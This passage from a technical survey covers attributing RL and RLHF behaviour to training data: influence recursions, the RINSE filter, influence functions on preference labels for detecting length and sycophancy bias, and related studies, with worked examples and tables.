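$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\theta}\big(g(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\theta}\big(g(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x)^\top\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the record's loss gradient. The data for round $t$ come from the policy at the start of that round, whose parameters have changed by $\Delta_t^{(0)}$. For step $j$ of the round, the full recursion is then

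$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B\,\Delta_t^{(0)}, \qquad B = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla \ell(\theta, x)\, \nabla \log P(x \mid \theta_t)^\top.$$

$A$ and $B$ are recomputed at every step, and $B$ accounts for the sampling effect. The score is $-\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \Delta_T$, with a minus sign because $\Delta$ describes the effect of removing the record. If $A$ were the identity matrix and $B$ were zero, the score would reduce to a TracIn term with the target's gradient taken at the end of training.

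### Computing the two products

RL-IF works backwards with a single vector $U$, which starts as $\nabla f(\theta_T)$, because following a separate $\Delta$ for every record would be far too slow. At each step it multiplies $U$ by $A$, using a Hessian-vector product. It computes this product by differentiating the inner product of the loss gradient and $U$. This takes about as much work as a few ordinary gradient calculations and avoids forming the Hessian, which would have 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters.

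The product with $B$ is simpler. For each record, RL-IF takes the inner product of the loss gradient and $U$, then multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by that number. It sums these vectors over the round and adds the total to $U$ when the backward pass reaches the start of the round. The score for each use of a record is the inner product of $-(\eta/b)\nabla\ell(\theta, z)$ and $U$ at that step. One backward pass can score every record in the window, but it needs the parameters from each step.

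PPO uses each record several times in a round, and each use gets its own score. Adding these scores estimates the effect of removing the record altogether. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* did the same in supervised learning and found that its estimates had a high rank correlation with the results of retraining, both when a sample was removed from one pass over the data and when it was removed from all of them.

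### A one-parameter example

This example uses the bandit in which only arm 1 pays. The policy's one parameter $\theta$ is the logit of the probability $p$ of pulling that arm. To keep the arithmetic short, the learner takes one gradient step per round on the loss $-R \log \pi_\theta(a)$, where $R$ is the reward, instead of using PPO's ratio. The learning rate is 0.8, and the target is the final value of $\theta$.

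Round 1 starts at $\theta = 0$ and contains one record, a pull of arm 1. Its loss gradient is $-(1-p) = -0.5$, so the step raises $\theta$ to 0.4 and $p$ to about 0.6. Removing the record gives $\Delta = 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.4$.

Round 2 contains ten records, six pulls of arm 1 and four of arm 0. Only the pulls of arm 1 have a loss. Each has a second derivative of $p(1-p) = 0.24$, for an average of 0.144 over the ten records, so

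$$A = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.144 \approx 0.885.$$

For $B$, each pull of arm 1 contributes its loss gradient times the gradient of its log-probability, or $-0.4 \times 0.4 = -0.16$. The average is −0.096, so

$$B = 0.8 \times 0.096 \approx 0.077.$$

| | Change in final $\theta$ from the recursion | Change from rerunning round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ten records | −0.4 × 0.885 = −0.354 | −0.353 |
| New pulls | −0.4 × (0.885 + 0.077) = −0.385 | −0.393 on average |

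The corresponding influence scores are +0.354 and +0.385. $A$ is below 1 because the less confident policy learns more from the same six rewards and catches up a little. $B$ offsets part of this, since the changed policy pulls arm 1 less often and so has fewer rewards to learn from.

### Tests on Ant and HalfCheetah

Setting $B$ to zero gives the optimization-only version of RL-IF. Liu and colleagues compared it with the full version on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They trained for two consecutive rounds using a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping, because the derivation requires a smooth loss and clipping makes the loss non-smooth. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, they removed the subset and retrained 32 times, collecting new rollouts with the updated policy. The table gives the mean LDS over three seeds, with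 standard errors.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Following a record through later steps clearly helped on Ant, where TracIn did not beat random by more than the error. But even the best values are low. The full version's Pearson correlations were 0.180 on Ant and 0.267 on HalfCheetah, so a linear fit to its scores would explain only about 3% and 7% of the variation between subsets.

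Much higher LDS values are possible on fixed data. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the derivative of a model's output with respect to each sample's weight by differentiating exactly through the whole training run. With the initialization and batch order fixed, they reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The earlier methods they tested reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10.

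The reinforcement learning test was harder in at least two ways. *MAGIC* removed 1% of the data at a time, whereas 4,096 records is as many as a whole round collects in Liu and colleagues' other experiments on these robots. A first-order estimate is likely to be less accurate for such a large change. New rollouts also add noise, although averaging 32 reruns removes much of it. By Vary and colleagues' formula, the noise variance would have to be about 950 times the variance between subsets to limit a perfect method to a correlation of 0.18. Random subsets this large may well have very similar effects, so a high ratio is possible, but errors in the scores probably also lower the correlation.

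The optimizer is one likely source of error. RL-IF's recursion assumes SGD, but Liu and colleagues trained both robots with Adam, where removing a record also affects later steps through the optimizer's running averages. Even a recursion that tracks those averages can be inaccurate. When Deng and colleagues tested theirs on a small image network, its rank correlation with true effects fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.09 at 0.001.

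RL-IF does better when the later data stay fixed. Liu and colleagues separately tested the removal of single records using logged rollouts. RL-IF's estimates correlated highly with retraining, and the correlation declined slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn did well over one round but failed over longer horizons. The optimization part of the recursion therefore seems sound, at least in that setting.

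### A bound on the sampling effect

Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling effect is usually small enough to ignore. They support this with a theorem as well as the nearly identical LDS values. Let $A_t$ be the matrix that carries a parameter change through the whole of round $t$ when only the optimization effect counts, and $C_t$ the matrix that includes both effects. Over the $H$ rounds after round $k$, in which the record was used, the theorem gives

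$$\Big\| \prod_t C_t - \prod_t A_t \Big\| \le \big(e^{\alpha} H^{\alpha} - 1\big) \prod_t \|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0 \Lambda)^2}.$$

$G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients, $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature, and $L_{\max}$ bounds how sensitive the data distribution is to the policy's parameters. The loss must be twice differentiable. The learning rate must shrink after the record is used, following $\eta_t = \eta_0/(M(t-k))$, where $M$ is the number of gradient steps per round. $\eta_0\Lambda$ must be below 1.

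The bound stays small largely because the learning rate shrinks. If $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound on the relative gap is 14% after five rounds and 32% after 100. With a constant learning rate, the relative gap in each round stays the same and the bound compounds. If the gap is 5% per round, the bound on the total is 28% after five rounds but about 130 times the optimization term after 100. The paper lists a single learning rate for each task in its experiments, so the theorem is of little use for predicting their long-run behaviour.

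On Ant, the conditions appear to fail even in the first round. The learning rate was 0.0001 and PPO made 20 passes over the buffer, so it took at least 20 gradient steps and $\eta_0$ was at least 0.002. Liu and colleagues measured a curvature of about 2,400, which makes $\eta_0\Lambda$ at least 4.8. The theorem also assumes SGD, so its constants don't describe Adam training directly.

Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two versions of RL-IF agree on the sign of a score. It compares the sampling effect with the product of the norms of $A_t$, which is an upper limit on how much the optimization effect could amplify a change. A particular record's optimization effect on the target may be far smaller, so that the sampling effect determines the sign. The bound is therefore compatible with Rege's proof that replay and recollection can have opposite signs.

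### What the nearly equal scores leave open

The LDS experiment had only two rounds, which gave the sampling effect little time to develop. Removing a record could affect later data collection only if the record came from the first round. In a run of 500 rounds, small changes in what the policy collects have many more chances to build up or fade.

RL-IF also leaves out part of the gradient when it computes $B$. A record's probability is the chance of reaching its state multiplied by the chance of choosing its action there, but RL-IF uses only the gradient of the second, $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose removing a record makes an agent in FrozenLake turn left at the start instead of right. The agent will probably visit different squares for the rest of the episode, but $B$ is computed as if its chance of reaching each square had not changed. If the policy affects the data only through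 its actions, one could estimate the missing gradient by adding the log-probability gradients of the earlier actions in the episode, although the sum would be noisy when episodes are long.

PPO's probability ratio makes this omission more serious. The ratio divides by the probability that the collecting policy gave to the action. If a changed policy chose some action twice as often, the buffer would hold about twice as many records of it, but each would have half the weight. For given states and advantages, the average gradient of PPO's main term would stay the same. The formula for $B$ counts the additional records without the reduction in their weight. It thus includes an effect that PPO cancels on average and leaves out the change in states visited, which PPO doesn't cancel. (The bandit example has no ratio and only one state, so neither problem arises there.)

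The equal LDS values are therefore good evidence that adding this version of $B$ makes little difference on Ant and HalfCheetah, but weaker evidence that the sampling effect is small. A more direct test would be to remove each subset and retrain twice, once on the logged rollouts and once on new ones, and compare the results.

In FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs with new rollouts to estimate the effects of removing single records over two rounds. The full version correlated best with these effects (0.687 ± 0.041), followed by TracIn (0.538 ± 0.165) and the optimization-only version (0.461 ± 0.161), but the standard errors are large enough that the differences could be due to chance.

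Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation by computing $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}/\Lambda$ from the quantities in their theorem. This ratio roughly indicates how much the sampling effect contributes.

| Task | Curvature $\Lambda$ | Sensitivity of the data $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ | Learning rate $\eta$ | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
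| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

The indicator is about 18,000 times as large for FrozenLake as for Ant, mainly because FrozenLake has much lower curvature and a higher learning rate. This fits the correlations, but three tasks are too few to show that the indicator predicts the sampling effect elsewhere. Liu and colleagues caution that the sampling effect may not be smaller in every setting, and they consider it an open question when it dominates.

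### Filtering a window of rounds with RINSE

Liu and colleagues used the optimization-only scores to build a data filter called RINSE. It works on several rounds at a time:

1. Starting from the current policy, run ordinary PPO for up to five rounds and save the buffers. End the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score all the records in the window, using the policy from the end of the window as the reference.
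3. Discard the records with the most negative scores, up to a chosen fraction.
4. Go back to the policy from the start of the window and train it again on the remaining records, one buffer after another.

If the average returns in four successive rounds were 10, 14, 17 and 15, the window would include only the first three rounds, because the return fell in the fourth. The next window then starts with the retrained policy.

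RINSE retrains on the buffers that the original policies collected, so discarding a record can't change the other data in the window. Within a window, therefore, only the replay effect matters, and the optimization-only score is designed to estimate it. RINSE could work well even if the sampling effect were large, so its success isn't evidence that the sampling effect is small. Changes in data collection matter only once the retrained policy starts the next window.

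During the second pass, the retrained policy gradually moves away from the policies that collected the buffers. RINSE limits this drift with a KL penalty, but the mismatch grows with the length of the window. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Liu and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 rounds. Lengthening the window improved early learning up to about four or five rounds, but going further didn't help and sometimes hurt slightly. The adaptive window matched or beat a fixed one on all four tasks where they compared the two. On Ant and BipedalWalker, training with a fixed window was slow and erratic.

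On both Ant and HalfCheetah, using the policy from the end of the window as the reference, with its own rollouts, led to higher final returns than using the policy from the start, which is closer to what IIF uses. Pairing the final policy with rollouts from the whole window also did worse than pairing it with only its own, even though it provided more data.

### Data and time on six control tasks

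Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with IIF and PPO on six tasks, with three seeds each. They measured how much data and time each method needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of PPO's best return, then averaged the results. All three methods used the KL version of PPO. Both filters used the discard fraction that worked best for IIF, so that setting didn't favour RINSE. The table shows data and time as percentages of what PPO needed, so lower is better.

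| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE needed the least data on every task. Liu and colleagues report an average reduction in rollouts of 42.8%, although their figures for the individual tasks average about 44%. RINSE also reached the highest peak return on all six tasks, but its lead over IIF was negligible on LunarLander and FrozenLake. The largest gain was on Ant, where the peak return was 1,643 for RINSE, 862 for IIF and 734 for PPO. RINSE's result there had a standard error of 409, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

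The savings in time were smaller and less consistent. Both filters took longer than PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, though RINSE was only 3% slower on Ant, which is within the error. Both were also slower on Hopper if PPO's best return is the only threshold. IIF was faster than RINSE on LunarLander.

RINSE scores the records and trains a second time, which adds between 62% and 128% to the time for each round. On Ant, a normal round takes 19.1 seconds, and RINSE adds 15.9 seconds for scoring and 5.5 for the second training pass, so scoring accounts for most of the extra time.

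These timings are hard to reconcile with the totals in the table. On Ant, RINSE uses 75% as much data as PPO and takes 2.12 times as long per round, so its total time should be about 159% of PPO's, well above the reported 103%. The same calculation gives a higher total than the table reports on all six tasks, and makes RINSE slower than PPO on four of them. The two sets of measurements may come from runs under different conditions, but until someone resolves the difference, the savings in data are more reliable than the savings in time.

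Those savings would matter more where data collection is slow. On Ant, collecting a round of data takes only 1.5 of the 19.1 seconds, so needing fewer rollouts saves little time beyond the training it avoids. On a physical robot, collection could take most of each round, so the time saved would offset the additional computation much more easily.

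## Tracing the reward model back to human preference labels

The reward model is the easiest part of RLHF to attribute to its training data. When developers collect the preference labels only once, the dataset is fixed, so there is no sampling effect to estimate. Influence functions then apply directly, though they are usually inaccurate on deep networks.

### The influence of one label

The reward model's loss on a labelled pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. A training step on this pair moves the reward model's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

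$$g_i = \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\big(\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first factor is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite label, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction pushes harder. To measure whether a label helped, we need a validation set of trusted comparisons. If $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on that set, the label's influence score is

$$I_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

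which is positive if the label lowered the validation loss.

Suppose each of ten pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reward model has a single parameter $\phi$, the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers. Eight pairs have the correct answer labeled as preferred, and the other two have flipped labels. Training sets $\sigma(\phi) = 0.8$, so $\phi = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the Hessian is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The validation set is one pair with the correct answer labeled as preferred.

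| Label | $g_i$ | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer preferred | +0.2 | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| Flipped | −0.8 | −0.100 | −0.105 |

Each flipped label has four times the influence of a correct one. Changing a flipped label back removes its harm and adds a helpful label, so the scores predict that the validation loss will fall by 0.125. Retraining lowers it by 0.118.

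If the validation pair had preferred the incorrect answer, the influence scores and leave-one-out effects in the table would all change sign. The score measures agreement with the validation set, so it can be used to find bad labels only if that set is reliable.

### Detecting biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether these scores could find biased labels. They took two sets of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one set, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In the other, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. The validation set for length bias had 2,629 comparisons where people preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy had 171 where they preferred the less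 sycophantic response.

The reward model was Llama-3-8B with 42 million trainable parameters, far too many for inverting the Hessian. Min and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf, which builds a simple matrix from each pair's gradient and averages the inverses of these matrices, instead of inverting their average. Each inverse has an exact formula, so the score becomes, up to a constant factor,

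$$\sum_{d}\left(u\cdot g_i - \frac{(u\cdot g_d)(g_d\cdot g_i)}{\lambda + g_d\cdot g_d}\right), \qquad u = -\nabla L_{\text{val}},$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. This needs only inner products between gradients, which survive compression fairly well. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a method much like CountSketch. For 100,000 pairs, this reduced the storage for gradients from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. The computation took about 11 hours, compared with 29 for DataInf without compression, and detected biased labels about equally well.

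The table compares detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random unflipped one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
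| Mahalanobis distance from the validation data | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also found more flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false alarm rate. The smallest lead was 5.3% over GPT-4o on length bias, and the largest was 25.6% over Gemini on the same task. Both language models are from 2024, so a current one might do better.

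An AUC of 0.8 is less useful when few labels are wrong, because most of the flagged labels can still be correct. When the detector caught 80% of the length-biased labels, it also flagged about a third of the others, so only one flagged pair in seven had a flipped label. For sycophancy, the figure was about one in sixteen.

The baselines also omit the obvious rule of flagging every pair whose preferred response is longer. This would catch all the labels flipped for length, and the proportions in the data suggest an AUC of roughly 0.65 to 0.7, better than any of the four baselines in the table. Part of the influence functions' advantage must come from a validation set that favours short responses. When Min and colleagues used comparisons favouring long responses instead, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, about as far below chance as it had been above. With short preferred responses from a different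 dataset, it was 0.620. But the validation set can be small, since about 50 comparisons were enough to detect either bias.

A test on the original, uncorrupted labels gives better evidence of practical value. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, judged pairs without seeing the existing labels. For length bias, they disagreed with the label in 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. For sycophancy, the numbers were 55 and 33.

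Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on the less sycophantic validation set and fell from 74% to 68% on the more sycophantic one, a net gain. The length experiment is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% where people preferred the shorter response, but fell from 45% to 38% where they preferred the longer one. Even the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels was right on only about 49% of the two sets combined, no better than guessing. The flips clearly made the reward model favour shorter responses, but we can't conclude from these figures that it became a good judge of helpfulness.

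### Guiding a labeller towards an expert

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used the scores to improve a labeller's judgement. They simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both saw the same ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Alice gave most weight to correctness and counted verbosity against a response, while some versions of Bob rewarded verbosity heavily.

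A reward model was trained on Bob's labels, and influence functions scored each label by its effect on the model's loss on Alice's labels. A linear classifier was then trained to separate the more helpful half of Bob's labels from the more harmful half, and its weights became Bob's new weights. Bob had initially agreed with Alice on about 73% of pairs. The new weights improved this agreement by 15.8%, but improved the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Selecting the labels by Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours instead reduced both agreement and accuracy.

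The method worked even though it treated half of Bob's labels as harmful when only about 27% disagreed with Alice's. But a real labeller can't simply adopt four new numerical weights, and may also rate a response's correctness differently from an expert. Nobody has yet shown that people label better after seeing influence scores.

### Choosing preference data

Later studies agree that many preference labels harm the model and that removing, reweighting or reversing them can improve it. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports stronger reward models after filtering out noisy pairs, and cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. It is less clear that the pairs with the highest scores make the best training set.

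Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question for direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. DPO trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses. It uses the same pairwise loss but replaces $r(x,y)$ with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The dataset is fixed, so influence functions can connect a label to the policy in one step.

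Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence score and continued training the policy on each third separately. Training on the lowest third made the policy worse on held-out pairs, as Min and colleagues' results suggest it would. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. The highest third helped at first, but then held-out loss rose, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another, so a score computed for one model may not be a good guide to training another.

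Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found a similar problem with reward models. They trained on 155,577 human comparisons and tested on separate comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. When they used TracIn or influence functions to select a small fraction of the training data, the test loss rose sharply. Both methods selected mostly pairs in which people preferred the longer response, so influence functions can introduce a length bias as well as detect one.

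Driss and colleagues did better by giving every pair an adjustable weight. They repeatedly differentiated the target loss through long stretches of training and adjusted the weights. The resulting reward model had a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of the selection methods. A reward model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693. Repeatedly adjusting the weights also accounts for interactions between pairs, which a single set of scores can't do.

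In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unwanted behaviour in a released model, OLMo 2 7B, to its DPO training data. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri measured the difference between the model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected responses in each of 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change in behaviour. In many of the top-ranked pairs, a compliant response was labelled as preferred to a refusal. Originally, 7.63% of the model's responses were harmful. The table gives the percentage after retraining without the top-ranked pairs.

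| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Activation differences | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

All three methods clearly found pairs that mattered, although the toxicity ratings, which involve no attribution, gave the best result with 3,000 pairs. Smaller differences may be due to chance, since the random results vary by 1.5 percentage points. Reversing the labels of 30,000 pairs chosen by activation differences reduced the rate further, to 1.66%. But reversing 30,000 random labels reduced it too, to 4.96%, so part of that improvement did not come from attribution.

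### From a label to the final policy

Xiao and Aranguri could check their rankings with one DPO run per intervention, and they leave it untested whether their method extends to RLHF. There, a label affects the policy only through the reward model. Let $w_i$ be the weight of label $i$ in the reward model's loss, $\theta_T$ the final policy's parameters and $f$ the target function. By the chain rule, the label's influence is

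$$\frac{df}{dw_i} = \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\; \underbrace{\frac{d\theta_T}{d\phi}}_{\text{reward model to policy}}\; \underbrace{\frac{d\phi}{dw_i}}_{\text{label to reward model}}.$$

The last factor is the part that Min and colleagues estimate, $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$. The middle one passes through every round of online training. Let $\delta$ be a small change in the reward model and $\Delta_t$ the change it has caused in the policy's parameters by the start of round $t$. Then

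$$\Delta_{t+1} = \underbrace{R_t\,\delta}_{\text{new rewards}} + \underbrace{A_t\,\Delta_t}_{\text{optimization effect}} + \underbrace{B_t\,\Delta_t}_{\text{sampling effect (missing)}}.$$

$R_t$ describes how new rewards for the same responses change the update. $A_t$ and $B_t$ are whole-round versions of the matrices in RL-IF, and $B_t$ accounts for the different responses that the changed policy generates. Since $\Delta_1 = 0$, the label affects the first round's update only through the rewards, but from the second round on it also changes the responses.

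Rescoring stored responses with the changed reward model and repeating the updates would capture $R_t$ and $A_t$, but not $B_t$. RL-IF estimates a version of $B_t$ when the reward function is fixed, but nobody appears to have combined RL-IF with influence functions for a reward model.

The missing term would not need separate treatment if policy optimization converged completely. The ideal policy under the KL penalty has a closed form, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which depends on the reward model but not on the responses collected during training. In the ten-pair example, removing one flipped label raises the reward gap from $\log 4$ to $\log 8$. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the ideal policy's probability of the correct answer rises from 80% to 89% with $\beta = 1$, and from 94.1% to 98.5% with $\beta = 0.5$. The effect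 on the log-odds is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so a weaker penalty makes the policy more sensitive to each label. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that PPO's target policy can be highly sensitive to the estimated reward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this closed form to connect labellers' bias to the policy's behaviour. It proves that optimization makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting policy's responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave a higher average reward to responses that endorsed a user's mistake than to responses that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as predicted.

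This work covers nearly the whole chain, but it concerns the overall bias of a population of labellers, not the effect of individual labels. The test that chooses among several responses also has no online loop, because it leaves the policy unchanged. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their theory idealizes both stages by assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimization.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, derive the middle factor, $d\theta/d\phi$, for reinforcement learning more generally. The policy's gradient is zero at an exact optimum, and differentiating that condition gives a formula for $d\theta/d\phi$ that contains an inverse Hessian. They avoid the inverse by using the closed form, which introduces an error when the policy network can't represent the ideal policy. They aim to optimize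 a reward function, not to attribute a policy to labels.

In *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) had earlier used the chain rule in supervised learning to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data. Their formula multiplies a pretraining example's influence on the pretrained parameters by the effect of those parameters on the final prediction, including the effect through fine-tuning. The estimates correlated well with the measured effects. However, both stages used fixed datasets, so changing the pretrained model did not change the fine-tuning examples, whereas in RLHF changing the reward model changes the responses the policy writes.

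No published study appears to have traced the effect of individual labels, or small groups of them, through the reward model to the final policy. Min and colleagues and Driss and colleagues trace labels only as far as the reward model. Hu and colleagues study the later stage, scoring the responses in PPO's buffer, and call the selection of preference data "orthogonal" to their work. A direct test would remove groups of labels, retrain the reward model and rerun policy optimization with new responses. If each run took 2.7 hours, as Hu and colleagues' toxicity task did, testing 100 groups with five seeds each would take about 56 days on one server, plus the time to train the reward models. This is a lot of compute, but feasible for a small model.

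### Collecting new labels for each new policy

Tracing the reward model back to preference labels becomes harder when developers repeat RLHF with new labels on the latest policy's responses. A label from the first cycle then affects which responses people compare in the second, so the preference dataset is no longer fixed.

Suppose a few labels in the first cycle wrongly favour long responses. The first policy learns to write long responses, so most pairs in the second cycle compare two long responses. Labellers then have few chances to correct the bias, so it may persist. But if the responses become so long that labellers notice and penalize the length, the new labels could correct the bias. An influence score computed with the second cycle's dataset fixed would not account for either effect.

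Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derived how a change in the policy affects the next reward model. In the simpler case where people rate single responses,

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\mathcal{I}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big),$$

where $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when the response gets slightly more weight. The policy's effect on the reward model is thus an average of ordinary influence functions, weighted by how the probability of each response changes. They extend the analysis to pairwise labels. The derivation assumes a strongly convex loss and a reward model trained to its optimum, neither of which holds exactly for a language model.

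PPO treats the reward model as fixed and ignores the policy's effect on its later retraining. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors and produce data that reinforce them when the reward model is retrained. They added a penalty based on TracIn to discourage this, and report that it prevented the problem in simulations and with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. Their work covers how the policy affects the retrained reward model, but doesn't trace a preference label from the first cycle through the policy to that reward model.

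Measuring a label's recollection effect over several cycles is also difficult because the changed policy writes responses that nobody has labelled. A simulator can rerun a lunar landing, but here people, or a model standing in for them, would have to compare the new responses. Importance weighting could in principle reuse the existing labels, provided that the prompts stay the same and people's judgements depend only on the responses they see. Each pair's weight would be the probability of both responses under the changed policy divided by their probability under the original one. If each response has 200 tokens and the changed policy makes every token 1% more likely, the weight is about 54, so a few pairs could easily dominate the estimate.

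## Scoring the model's own responses during RLHF

Once developers freeze the reward model, the rest of RLHF is online training on the policy's own responses. IIF and RINSE, the single-round and multi-round filters already tested on control tasks, can be applied to language models with a few changes. Shu and colleagues designed a third filter, influence-guided PPO (I-PPO), for models that write out their reasoning.

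### From single actions to whole responses

In a control task, IIF scores one action in one state. For RLHF, Hu and colleagues score a prompt and its whole response together. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. They therefore replace $f^{\text{return}}$ with a sequence-level target,

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \hat A_{-1}(x,y)\big),$$

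where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\hat A_{-1}$ is the advantage estimate at the last token. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so every token gets the same weight.

Suppose a three-token response gets a reward score of 2.0. With no discount and the usual weight of 0.95 on later surprises, the two targets weight its tokens as follows.

| Token | Predicted value before the token | KL penalty | Weight in $f^{\text{return}}$ | Weight in $f^{\text{seq}}$ |
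|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

The last weight is 2.0 − 0.1 − 1.5 = 0.4. The reference model gives the first token a low probability, so the token's large penalty makes its advantage negative, even though the response scored better than expected. Under $f^{\text{seq}}$, the reward model's score determines the direction for the whole response.

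Hu and colleagues compared the two targets. With $f^{\text{return}}$, the policy improved faster than standard PPO at first, but it soon levelled off and ended no better than standard PPO. The policy trained with $f^{\text{seq}}$ clearly did better than both.

The last advantage is an odd measure of a whole response, however, because it compares the reward score with a prediction made when only one token is missing. If a response opens with an insult, a good value function will predict a low score by the end, perhaps −2.0. If the actual score is −1.8 and the last penalty is negligible, the last advantage is +0.2, and $f^{\text{seq}}$ favours making the insulting response more likely. The target should therefore work best when the value function is still poor at predicting scores from unfinished responses. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing each response's reward with those of other responses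 to the same prompt.

### IIF on a detoxification task

Hu and colleagues tested IIF on their toxicity task, using the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B. Given the first 10 to 15 tokens of a passage, the model generated 30 more. The reward was the raw output of a hate-speech classifier for the label "neutral".

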